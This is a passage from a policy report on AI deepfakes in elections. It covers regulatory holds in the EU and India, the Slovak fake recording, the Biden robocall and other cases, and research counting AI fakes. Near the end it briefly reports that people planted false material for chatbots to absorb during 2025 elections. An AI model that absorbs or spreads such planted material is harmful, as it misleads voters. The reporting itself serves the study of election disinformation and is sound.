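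The other proceedings against X have also been slow. The case that opened in December 2023 led to a €120 million fine two years later. According to eucrim, the breaches included an inadequate public archive of advertisements and poor access to data for researchers. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for fixing them, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Neither step settled anything about Grok. Politics may have added to the delay. The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025) reports that the Commission held up one of its cases while it negotiated tariffs with Washington. Around the same time, the Polish government was pressing the Commission to investigate Grok over antisemitic posts, which it did six months later.

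X and the Commission settled the 2024 hold within about a week, when an election was close and X wanted to launch, but the legal question of whether X had assessed the risks first is still open two and a half years later. If a company refused to cooperate shortly before a vote, the Commission could threaten it with a large fine, but judging by past cases, the fine would arrive long after the winners had taken office.

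### India's permission rule

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent its advisory to online platforms on 1 March 2024, seven weeks before the first round of a general election. Anyone offering Indian users an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India", according to the text NDTV quoted. The requirement covered chatbots and image generators, as well as "software(s) or algorithm(s)" in general. Companies also had to label such models as fallible.

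The ministry also required platforms to make sure that their systems did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of the electoral process. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), platforms had to use a pop-up to warn users about unreliable answers and attach permanent identifying data to AI-generated content. SCC Online records that they had 15 days to report what they had done, and that the ministry warned of penal consequences for breaking the underlying law.

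The ministry's earlier advisories, in November and December 2023, dealt with deepfakes, but the new one followed a dispute over a chatbot's answer. In late February a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that this broke India's rules for online intermediaries and its criminal law. The ministry issued the advisory about a week later. It did not cite Gemini as its reason, but Udayavani, like most of the Indian press, linked the two.

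The government's authority to require permission was doubtful from the start. Sinha (2024) explains in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that an advisory has no statutory force in India and can only clarify what existing law requires. The ministry cited no provision that allowed it to demand prior approval. It relied on its 2021 rules for intermediaries (companies that carry other people's content), which 17 court petitions were already challenging. The Internet Governance Project adds that the rules don't clearly treat an AI model as an intermediary.

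Companies still couldn't safely ignore the advisory. Indian law protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post, but only if it takes the precautions that the rules require. In *Analysis*, a law firm's study of the episode, Tripathy (2024) points out that a company that disregarded a non-binding advisory might still be found in breach of those binding precautions. A large platform with millions of Indian users would hesitate to risk that for one new chatbot.

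A company that wanted to comply had no way to do so. Tripathy points out that there was no testing standard, certification, recognised laboratory, application procedure or list of what to submit. The ministry also did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". Every large language model makes mistakes and most change constantly, so an official could have applied either term to any of them.

### Two weeks of objections

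Start-ups reacted first, and several complained that the rule would put small companies out of business and leave the field to large ones that could afford the extra testing and manage the approval process. Others called it a new "licence raj", after the system of industrial permits that India largely dismantled in 1991. On 4 March, three days after the advisory, Chandrasekhar posted on X that only "significant platforms" needed permission and that start-ups did not.

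Exempting small companies answered the complaint but weakened the case for the rule, because a small company's model can produce a forged speech as easily as a large one's. The Internet Governance Project cites Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that had just launched and was soon giving inaccurate and invented answers, but attracted much less attention than Gemini. The exemption was also announced in a minister's post, which cannot change a document that on its face applies to every platform.

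Chandrasekhar then offered a different justification. He wrote that platforms could be liable for unlawful output if they put experimental models on the public internet, and that they could protect themselves by seeking permission first. Sinha asks which law allows the government to offer this protection, and why the government should deny it to start-ups if it is worth having. These are good objections, and the ministry seems never to have answered them.

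India's IT ministry withdrew the permission requirement on 15 March. The replacement text let companies offer under-tested models as long as they labelled the "possible inherent fallibility" of the output, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*, which quotes it. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* says the ministry also dropped the 15-day report. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the new version went to eight large social media companies. The Election Commission announced the voting dates on 16 March, so the permission rule ended before the official campaign began.

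Much of the rest survived, including the pop-up warnings, the identifying data and the ban on bias. Tripathy considers the last two the hardest to obey. Most Indian languages give nouns a grammatical gender, for example, so a model may produce gendered sentences that nobody intended, and some biases appear only once people start using a system. The warnings were easier to comply with, since a standard disclaimer could satisfy the ministry, but a disclaimer would hardly have helped a voter who heard a cloned voice in an unlabelled forwarded message.

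Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, sees the reversal as a sign of agility. His *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) argues that the government was trying to leave room for innovation while keeping the option of acting against companies whose tools spread misinformation. The ministry did correct its mistake quickly, but it could do so because it had no approval office to close and no applications to return. Sinha, writing before the reversal, compared the advisory to a draft encryption policy that India published in 2015 and withdrew within a month.

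Even a well-drafted advisory would have done little to reduce election fakes, because the Indian parties and supporters who used AI heavily in the 2024 campaign already had the tools they needed.

### The three-hour rule

India's Election Commission issued a narrower order on 6 May 2024, when two of the seven rounds of voting were over. It told political parties not to publish deepfakes or other false material on social media, whatever tool was used to make it. Parties had to remove any such post within three hours of learning about it and warn the person in the party who was responsible.

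This three-hour rule fits the harm much better than a permission rule does. Parties are easy to identify, have public official accounts, and want to stay on good terms with the body that runs the election. The deadline is also short enough to matter in the last days of a campaign. In November 2023, the ministry had given platforms 24 hours to take down a deepfake after a complaint, which could have used up most of the final day.

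The rule applied only to parties, which rarely need to post the worst material themselves because an anonymous supporter can do it. The three hours also began when the party learned of the post, and a party could claim to have learned of it late. By then, people may have forwarded the video on WhatsApp, where the party cannot delete their copies.

### Who was able to decide, and how fast

The EU's intervention affected one feature of one product for 25 days, while India's first advisory could have applied to any AI system that could be considered unreliable, with no end date. The EU also had a much stronger legal basis, because the duty to assess a new function already existed when the Commission learned of Grok's summaries, so X could read it in advance and plan for it. Indian companies learned of their new duty on a Friday evening and had to work out what it meant from a minister's posts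 the following Monday.

In both cases, though, the steps taken quickly were informal. The Commission did not order X to wait, and the public learned about the hold from X's own post and an unnamed official. Neither explained what the concerns were or what would have satisfied them. That probably helped the Commission and X reach an agreement before the election, but it also left voters and other companies planning launches without stated reasons for the hold or a decision they could challenge.

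Secrecy of this kind is more worrying when the officials have a stake in the election. Modi's party named Chandrasekhar as a candidate for a seat in Kerala on 2 March, the day after the advisory. He had just accused Google of breaking the law over an answer that displeased his party leader. Under the permission rule, Google would have needed his ministry's approval for its next experimental model, and the ministry could have called that model unreliable without applying any published test. Even if the ministry never refused a model, the need for its approval would give a company reason to make its chatbot say less about the officials in charge. Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions in India that month, although it had announced plans to limit election answers the previous December.

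The Commission also had a stake in the European elections. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was seeking a second term as the lead candidate of the centre-right parties, and Musk was one of the Commission's loudest critics. Nothing suggests that she or her colleagues delayed Grok's summaries to protect her. The DSA makes such abuse harder, because platforms must treat damage to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines ask them to show that their moderation treats candidates equally. But these protections work through written assessments and published decisions, and an informal understanding about a launch date can be reached without either.

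One way to reduce the danger is to give the decision to someone who isn't running for office. India's Election Commission is a better choice than a ministry because it is formally independent of the government, though under a 2023 law the prime minister and a minister he chooses outnumber the leader of the opposition on the panel that selects its members. Another way is to make sure that courts can intervene before the vote. Courts can act quickly against a formal rule. On 20 March 2024 the Indian government activated a fact-check unit that could label online information about the government's work as false, and platforms that left such material up risked losing their legal protection. The Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day, and in September the Bombay High Court struck down the rule behind it (Chambers, *Investing in AI in India*). A court has much less to suspend when the government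 issues an advisory with no legal basis or a regulator makes a quiet agreement with a company.

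## Fake recordings in the last days of a campaign: Slovakia and after

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be planning to rig the vote. The other voice seemed to belong to Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative journalist, but the conversation never took place. Progressive Slovakia lost to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, and several newspapers asked whether a deepfake had decided an election for the first time.

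Earlier that month, Suleyman had published his scenario of a fake video released three days before a vote. Slovakia is probably the closest real case.

### How the recording spread

The clip lasts two minutes and thirteen seconds and shows a still image of the two supposed speakers. The voices discuss buying Roma people's votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. The sound was so poor that the clip's maker added subtitles. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), Tódová recalls thinking that nobody could believe it, because the intonation was wrong and the pauses were unnatural. Friends then told her that their college-educated colleagues believed it.

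Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed most of that Thursday:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it on Telegram from a private account called "Gabika Ha" |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on two Facebook accounts |
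| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start examining it |
| About 16:00 | Police publish a general warning about AI fakes |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic |

Harabin's post got about 13,000 views and Marček's two posts about 50,000. AFP's fact-checker put the Facebook total above 100,000, with another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Nobody could count the people who received it by chain email or in closed groups. Facebook labelled the clip false that day, but Marček's copy was still up in November.

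Nobody has established who made the clip. On the same day, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a win for Progressive Slovakia. Daniel Milo, who ran the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats, saw similarities but said he could not prove a connection. Agence Europe's *Slovakian centre for combating hybrid threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures* quotes the centre's complaint that platforms responded slowly and inadequately to reports during the election. The centre said it had reported one video to Meta 48 times. Meta dealt with just over half of those reports.

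AFP published its correction about seven hours after Marček's posts and 33 hours before the polls opened, although people often cite the case to show that a late fake leaves no time for one. Reliable news does take time to produce, which gives liars a head start, as Jackson and Conroy (2024) point out in *Apocalypse later*. But in this case, getting the correction to the people who had heard the recording was harder than producing it in time. Some of them had received the recording in places where no fact-checker could attach a label.

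The argument also assumes that a correction changes votes. According to research reviewed in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. If so, another week might have convinced more Slovaks that the recording was fake without winning Šimečka many votes. The finding is also a reason to doubt that the recording lost him many votes.

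### What the silence period did

Slovakia's silence period had begun that morning. According to ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the 2023 campaign had to stop 48 hours before election day. Including election day, the silence lasts almost three days.

In the version in force in spring 2022, Slovakia's campaign law, *Zákon o volebnej kampani* (Zbierka zákonov, 2014), barred radio, television, print publications and news agencies from publishing information for or against a candidate until voting ended. It also banned the publication of opinion polls. A party that kept campaigning risked a fine of €30,000 to €300,000, and a publisher that broke the ban risked €1,000 to €10,000.

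A silence period is supposed to give voters time to think and prevent last-minute accusations that the victim cannot answer. It could prevent them fairly well when a few broadcasters and newspapers carried nearly all political news, because the ban stopped the accusation as well as the reply. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call the silence period a remnant of that era. Because the law was enforced through fines on identifiable people, whoever was behind "Gabika Ha" in 2023 had little to fear from it, much less than Šimečka's party or the Slovak press did.

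The Dial reports that neither the media nor the government was allowed to make specific statements about the fake. Officials could say only that it concerned the leader of one of the parties, and the police warning didn't mention Šimečka or the recording. A voter who had just heard the clip could easily have read the warning without realizing it was about that clip.

The text of the law looks less strict than this. It exempted internet broadcasting and defined campaigning as promotional activity that people usually pay for, which arguably leaves out a politician's unpaid denial. Šimečka did respond to the recording in a Facebook video, as Sybera (2023) reported in *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign*, and Tódová's editor wrote that the sentences attributed to her were made up. Foreign media could report freely, and Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election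 Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) described the recording on Friday afternoon.

The silence period weakened the rebuttal but didn't prevent it. The ban restricted television and radio news the most, and they could have reached people who would never look at Šimečka's Facebook page. A legislature could fix much of this by explicitly letting the press and officials correct false material that appears during the silence, so that a police press office doesn't have to guess whether it may respond.

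### Whether it decided the election

Smer won 22.94% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 17.95%, according to The Slovak Spectator. The claim that the fake decided the election rests mostly on the idea that Šimečka was ahead until it appeared. De Nadal and Jančárik themselves write at one point that he lost "despite leading in the polls".

Fico's party, Smer, wasn't clearly ahead in the polls. Six polling firms finished surveys in the week before the pre-election silence began. Smer led in four of them, and Progressive Slovakia led in the other two by 0.3 points. Smer averaged 19.7% and Progressive Slovakia 18.3%. In *Slovakia's September 2023 Election*, the US-based National Democratic Institute also wrote that Fico appeared to be the favourite.

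Šimečka led in both exit polls, which question people who have just voted. The recording had been circulating for two days by then, so the exit polls already reflected any votes it changed. Polling error can explain why his lead disappeared in the count, but the recording can't. *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare* (Dohnal, 2023) summarises a newspaper analysis which found that every firm underestimated Smer, apparently because some of its anti-system voters refuse to talk to pollsters.

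Progressive Slovakia, the party under attack, finished within half a point of its polling average, while Smer finished more than three points above its own. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake played a key role by mobilising disenchanted voters. The results fit that explanation better than the idea that the recording drove away Šimečka's supporters. But the paper describes its analysis as speculative, for lack of data, and the same pattern would appear if pollsters had missed some of Smer's voters.

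Smer's lead was also probably too large for the recording to explain, even though emails and private messages could have spread it further. Smer won by about 148,000 votes, so the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for the lead. The known posts had about 143,000 views in total, so roughly every second view would have had to convert one of Šimečka's voters, and some of the views were presumably by people who already disliked him.

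A much smaller effect could still have mattered, because Slovak governments are coalitions. Fico's Smer governed with Hlas and the Slovak National Party, which cleared parliament's 5% threshold by fewer than 19,000 votes. Without the National Party, Smer and Hlas would probably have fallen short of a majority. A story about liberals stealing the election might have brought the National Party some extra votes, but there is no evidence that it did.

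De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's victory by conditions that existed long before the recording. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin outlets had been trying to influence Slovak opinion since at least 2010, and support for Ukraine was falling. This shows that Fico could have won without the fake, but it doesn't measure what the fake added. De Nadal and Jančárik don't dismiss the recording, and they note that politicians did much of the spreading and that widespread distrust made people receptive to it.

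Measuring the effect would require data that nobody seems to have. Comparing polls from before and after wouldn't be enough, because with two separate polls of 1,000 people, sampling error alone can make a party on 18% appear to move by up to about 3.4 points. Researchers would do better to question the same voters before and after 28 September, and ask whether they had heard the recording and whether they voted. They would also have to account for Harabin's followers, who were never likely to vote for Šimečka. For that, they would need some accident that exposed similar people to different amounts of the fake, such as one platform blocking it hours before another.

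The sample would have to be very large. *Don't Panic (Yet)* describes an experiment that showed political advertising to about two million persuadable American voters over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. A single shocking recording differs from months of advertisements and could have a larger effect. But if its effect was as small as that of the advertisements, a survey of ordinary size would miss it.

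### Three fakes that were easier to check

Three later fakes made claims that an official could refute in one sentence.

| Fake | When it appeared | Reach | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden robocall, New Hampshire | 21 January 2024, two days before the primary | 5,000 to 25,000 calls, by the state's estimate | Public warning from the attorney general the next day | Biden won with about 64% |
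| Mauricio Macri video, Buenos Aires | 17 May 2025, the evening before the vote | Spread widely on X; no reliable count of viewers | Order to remove it the same night | The party under attack came third with 16% |
| Catherine Connolly video, Ireland | 21–22 October 2025, two to three days before the vote | Tens of thousands on Facebook | Removal after about six hours | Connolly won with 63% |

In New Hampshire, calls using a clone of Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording. Biden's name wasn't on the ballot because of a dispute over the primary calendar, so his supporters had to write it in. They did so in large numbers, and nobody has shown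 that the calls reduced turnout.

In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, an offence that doesn't depend on AI. He said he would not pay. The telephone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, including 11 felony counts of voter suppression. He had admitted arranging the calls but said he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved it.

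The Buenos Aires fake was better designed to change votes. It showed Macri, a former president of Argentina, announcing that his party had withdrawn its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asking people to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. The two parties competed for many of the same voters, so someone who believed the video could easily switch to Adorni. The video also appeared during Argentina's silence period. Macri's party complained that night, and the city's electoral tribunal gave X two hours to take the posts down.

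Adorni came first with 30.1%, 2.8 points ahead of a centre-left rival. To account for that lead, the video would have had to win him about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have voted for Lospennato. That is much more plausible than the shift needed in Slovakia, but it still seems unlikely for a clip released the night before the vote, and polls had already put Lospennato third. The election filled seats in the city legislature in proportion to votes, so coming first mattered more for prestige than for the number of seats won.

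The Irish video imitated a bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ, with fake versions of two of its journalists. It showed Connolly withdrawing and reported that the election would not go ahead. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn that month, which may have made the story easier to believe. Connolly said publicly that she was still running, and broadcasters could report her denial. Ireland's media regulator had dropped its own last-day ban on election coverage in 2024, partly because of false stories like this. Connolly won by more than 30 points, so the fake didn't decide the result, although it may have kept a few people from voting.

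A correction is much more likely to work in these cases than it was in Slovakia. A Connolly supporter who learns that she is still a candidate no longer has a reason to stay away from the polls, while a Slovak who learned that the recording was fake might still have suspected Šimečka of cheating. Having time to respond matters most for false claims like Connolly's withdrawal, because a correction before people vote can undo nearly all the damage.

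### What a release hold could have changed

New Hampshire is the only one of the four cases in which the tool is publicly known. Carpenter said he used ElevenLabs to make the recording in less than 20 minutes for a dollar. The company had opened its voice cloner to the public in January 2023, a year before the call, so a hold on new releases in the month before the primary would have made no difference. A guardrail might have stopped him from making the recording with that product. ElevenLabs began blocking clones of Biden's voice within weeks of the call.

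Slovakia is the strongest case for a hold. Older voice cloners often handled small languages badly, and ElevenLabs added Slovak on 22 August 2023, 39 days before the election. There is no evidence that the forger used that update, but if they did, a 60-day hold would have kept it from them and a 30-day hold would not. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who examined the clip for Kőváry Sólymos, could not tell whether someone had generated the speech from scratch or recorded it and changed the voices afterwards. The second method needs only a Slovak speaker and free software that was already online.

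Nobody has publicly identified the tools behind the Macri and Connolly videos. OpenAI launched Sora 2, a new version of its video generator, 24 days before the Irish vote, so a 30-day hold on releases before the election would have delayed it. But Sora 2 was at first available only by invitation in the United States and Canada, and there is no sign that the forger had it. By 2025 people had been making fake clips of politicians and newsreaders for years, and hours of footage of Macri, Connolly and the RTÉ journalists were online for anyone to copy.

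## What counts of AI fakes in the 2024 and 2025 elections found

The Slovak recording and the New Hampshire robocall became famous because they were alarming, so they are a poor guide to how often people used AI to deceive voters. Several groups tried to measure this. One found AI incidents in 80% of the countries that voted in 2024, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI accounted for less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms. Both figures can be right, because a country counts toward the 80% even if it had only a few incidents.

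### Lists of incidents

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had recorded in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39, nearly half of which were attempts to improve campaign material. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis spoke to voters by typing his words and having a clone of his voice read them aloud. Kapoor and Narayanan also classed chatbots' wrong answers as non-deceptive because nobody intended them, so not everything in this half was harmless. The other half includes four financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide.

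That is surprisingly few, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED may have missed many cases. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, had 133 entries, although it began in September 2023.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, found 215 incidents. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source. IPIE listed 69% as harmful, which sounds much worse than Kapoor and Narayanan's result. But it built its database from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a vicious fake than about a translated speech. IPIE's press release (2025) describes these incidents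 as "portrayed" as harmful.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only fakes that went viral. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the institute confirmed 16 during the 2024 UK general election. It found 11 in that summer's French and European Parliament elections combined. For the US presidential campaign, the institute reported "far higher" but "still relatively moderate" volumes, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

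An earlier count by the Turing Institute was much lower than IPIE's, but the two measured different things. In May 2024 the institute reported AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That is 17%, compared with IPIE's 80%. IPIE counted any political use of AI that the media reported, even a party's own posters, while the Turing Institute looked for interference. IPIE also left out uncompetitive elections, and the Turing Institute published before many of 2024's largest elections.

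All these lists depend on someone noticing a fake, recognising it as AI and reporting it, so a forgery good enough to fool everyone would be missing from them.

### AI's share of misinformation

Other researchers and fact-checkers measured how much of the misleading or widely shared material came from AI. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's review of the evidence, collects several of these figures:

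| Who counted | What they examined | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the 2024 elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Researchers in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Researchers in Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
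| News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit | Misinformation about the US election | About 6% |

Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, as Government Technology points out. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* says Meta's report lacked detail and other platforms published no full account. But people with no stake in Meta's reputation found similar figures, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the result.

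A low share doesn't rule out a large effect from a single fake. If 20 of 2,000 false posts were made with AI, the share is 1%, even when one of those 20 reached more people than all the others combined. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and they can't check messages that nobody shows them.

The Indian figure is the most useful here because it comes from private messages. The researchers started with about two million WhatsApp messages, picked out the viral ones, and found AI content in fewer than two dozen of those. The sample would have missed fakes that circulated in only a few groups.

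### One week of images in Canada

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) used social media posts instead of press reports. They gathered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April, and ran a detector on them. It flagged 5.9%, or about 11,000 images. They call all of these deepfakes, but about half were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits.

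The detector made mistakes in both directions. In a test on images from the same collection, it caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. If *p* is the true share of AI images, the share it flags should be:

0.779 × *p* + 0.008 × (1 − *p*)

Correcting the flagged share of 5.9% for the detector's errors gives a true share of about 6.6%, which supports the researchers' view that their total is slightly too low. On Bluesky, the detector flagged only 2.2% of images. The same calculation gives a true share of 1.8% there, and more than a third of the flagged images would be real. When fakes are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can distort the count.

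The detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% from left-leaning ones. But most of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were uncommon across the political spectrum. On X alone, the gap was smaller, at 9.7% for the right and 6.5% for the left. A language model inferred each person's politics from five recent posts, which left many accounts unclassified.

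Hardly anyone saw most of these images. AI images made up 7.9% of the images collected from X but received only 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The people who posted them often had small followings. Realistic images that looked like news were less common, but they drew more views than most other kinds of political fake. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that a few credible fakes are more dangerous than a large volume of AI images.

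The study covered only still images on three platforms, so it could not have found videos in family WhatsApp groups or cloned voices in phone calls.

### Promotion and mass production in Taiwan and India

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people who make or monitor political content. The interviews took place in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and in India that June, just after voting ended. In Taiwan they mainly interviewed fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who try to counter manipulation. In India they also interviewed creators, including political consultants and influencers.

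People working to counter manipulation had expected forged attacks on candidates but saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sorted AI depictions of candidates by whether they were praise or attacks and whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden. Indian creators often chose praise, or made the AI obvious with labels or a cartoonish style, because a hidden attack could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told the researchers that deepfakes had ended up with two uses, voter outreach and political memes.

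In Taiwan, the interviewees worried less about any single lie than about campaigns to make an opinion look more popular than it was. One technique, "AIPasta", uses AI to reword the same message many times. The copies look like independent comments, so people and automated filters have more trouble spotting them than identical copies. AI also makes it cheaper to translate propaganda and turn text into audio or video. A list of incidents is a poor way to measure such campaigns, because journalists may not report any of the individual comments if they are all bland.

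These interviews have limits too, because consultants have good reason to tell a researcher that their work is open and legal, especially when the lead researcher works for Microsoft. It is still plausible that fear for their reputations kept Indian consultants from making deceptive fakes, but that fear would not restrain an anonymous account or a foreign government.

### What forgers could do without AI

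For each of the 39 deceptive cases on WIRED's list, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. They thought an impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall about as easily.

Many forgers used cheapfakes, which are fakes made without AI. Someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so he seemed to predict victory for Narendra Modi. Others slowed down Kamala Harris's speech to make her sound drunk, or hired actors to accuse her of a hit-and-run. The News Literacy Project recorded cheapfakes seven times as often as AI fakes in the US campaign. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Two of the biggest falsehoods late in the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, didn't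 depend on AI either, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

This is strong evidence that AI added little risk for the fakes people actually made in 2024. It is weaker evidence about mass production. A few hundred dollars is enough to hire an actor to forge one recording, though the actor could later reveal the forgery. It isn't enough to produce the same message in a dozen languages and a thousand wordings.

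*Don't Panic (Yet)* adds that if a convincing AI fake takes only minutes to make, propagandists may use AI for jobs they once did with crude editing. Later counts of AI fakes would then rise even if the total amount of deception stayed the same.

### Simon and Altay's case that AI's effect was overstated

Predictions for the 2024 elections were dire. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse* (2024). Simon and Altay argue that such predictions were wrong because they overlooked how people use information. They cite the general difficulty of mass persuasion and also respond to several specific fears.

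In response to fears of a flood of misinformation, Simon and Altay argue that extra fakes still compete for the same attention. The internet already had plenty of falsehoods for people who wanted them, and most of those people look for material that fits their views. The Turing Institute's US research, which tracked how three prominent fakes spread, supports this. It found that well-known people were responsible for much of the spread. A parody video of Harris peaked after Elon Musk shared it. News organisations also helped spread a fake image of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt on Trump's life, even though they reported that it was fake.

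They worry little about better-quality fakes, because people judge a video partly by who shares it. They expect a blurry phone clip from the BBC to have more influence than a flawless one from a stranger. This seems right about trust, but the Canadian results are some evidence that quality matters too, since realistic images attracted more views than most cruder political ones. A forger can also imitate a trusted source, as the maker of the Irish video did with an RTÉ bulletin.

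AI could also tailor a message to each voter, though Simon and Altay argue that campaigns often lack accurate data about individuals and still have to pay to reach them. Many campaigns also don't use the tools they have. A review by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that most campaign teams in 2024 used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails and posts.

Simon and Altay respond to concerns about chatbots' wrong answers by pointing out that friends and relatives are often wrong too, and people cope. The comparison works for political opinions but less well for a registration deadline, because a relative who gets the date wrong misleads a few people, while a chatbot may repeat the same error to everyone who asks. Simon and Altay also doubt that people will adopt an AI companion's politics, since even long-term romantic partners rarely change each other's political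 views.

Finally, they argue that a large effect would have left traces, such as results far from what polls had predicted or odd patterns in turnout. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections but not subtler ones.

### What the counts could have missed

The Turing Institute's May 2024 report used a similar test and found no clear sign that AI had moved results away from what polls predicted. That test can only detect big effects. As in Slovakia, ordinary polling error could hide a one-point shift, which is enough to decide a close election.

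In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told the UK Parliament in January 2025 that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI had a meaningful effect on results, which is a weaker claim than saying it had none. The same uncertainty applies to cheapfakes, speeches and everything else in a campaign. It justifies more research, but it isn't evidence that AI changed any result.

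Surveys don't settle whether deepfakes swayed voters. In one, 48% of Americans said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. But Simon and Altay note that political messages look much more effective when researchers ask people how persuasive the messages are than when they measure whether opinions changed.

Audio is probably the largest gap in these counts. The Canadian researchers examined only images, and no count covered ordinary phone calls. The Biden robocall reached thousands of people, but calls to 40 election workers in a cloned voice might never appear in any database.

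Stockwell also considers the risk higher in local elections than in national ones, because voters often know little about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. Simon and Altay concede a similar point, that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates.

AI fakes can also harm candidates in ways that vote totals don't measure. During the UK campaign, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, and several of the women said they felt distressed or sick. In Brazil and Mexico, attackers disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates, according to International IDEA's *Artificial intelligence and information integrity*. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) warns that such abuse may discourage people from standing in future elections. If it does, the damage happens when people are deciding whether to run, long before any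 election window opens. A ban on making deepfake pornography would help them much more than a hold on new models in the last month of the campaign.

Simon and Altay's critics also argue that the AI tools of 2024 were weak. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* agrees that the worst predictions did not come true but expects greater effects later. Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) reports that the 2025 elections saw attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. It also reports that people planted false material for chatbots to absorb. Parties were using AI more openly too. During Germany's 2025 election, about 7% of Facebook and Instagram posts from the party accounts of the far-right AfD contained AI content, according to Democracy Reporting International.

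Simon and Altay's point about attention still holds, because better tools don't create a larger audience. But the low counts of AI fakes from 2024 are weak evidence about how much risk a video generator that didn't exist then would add.

### Doubt about real footage

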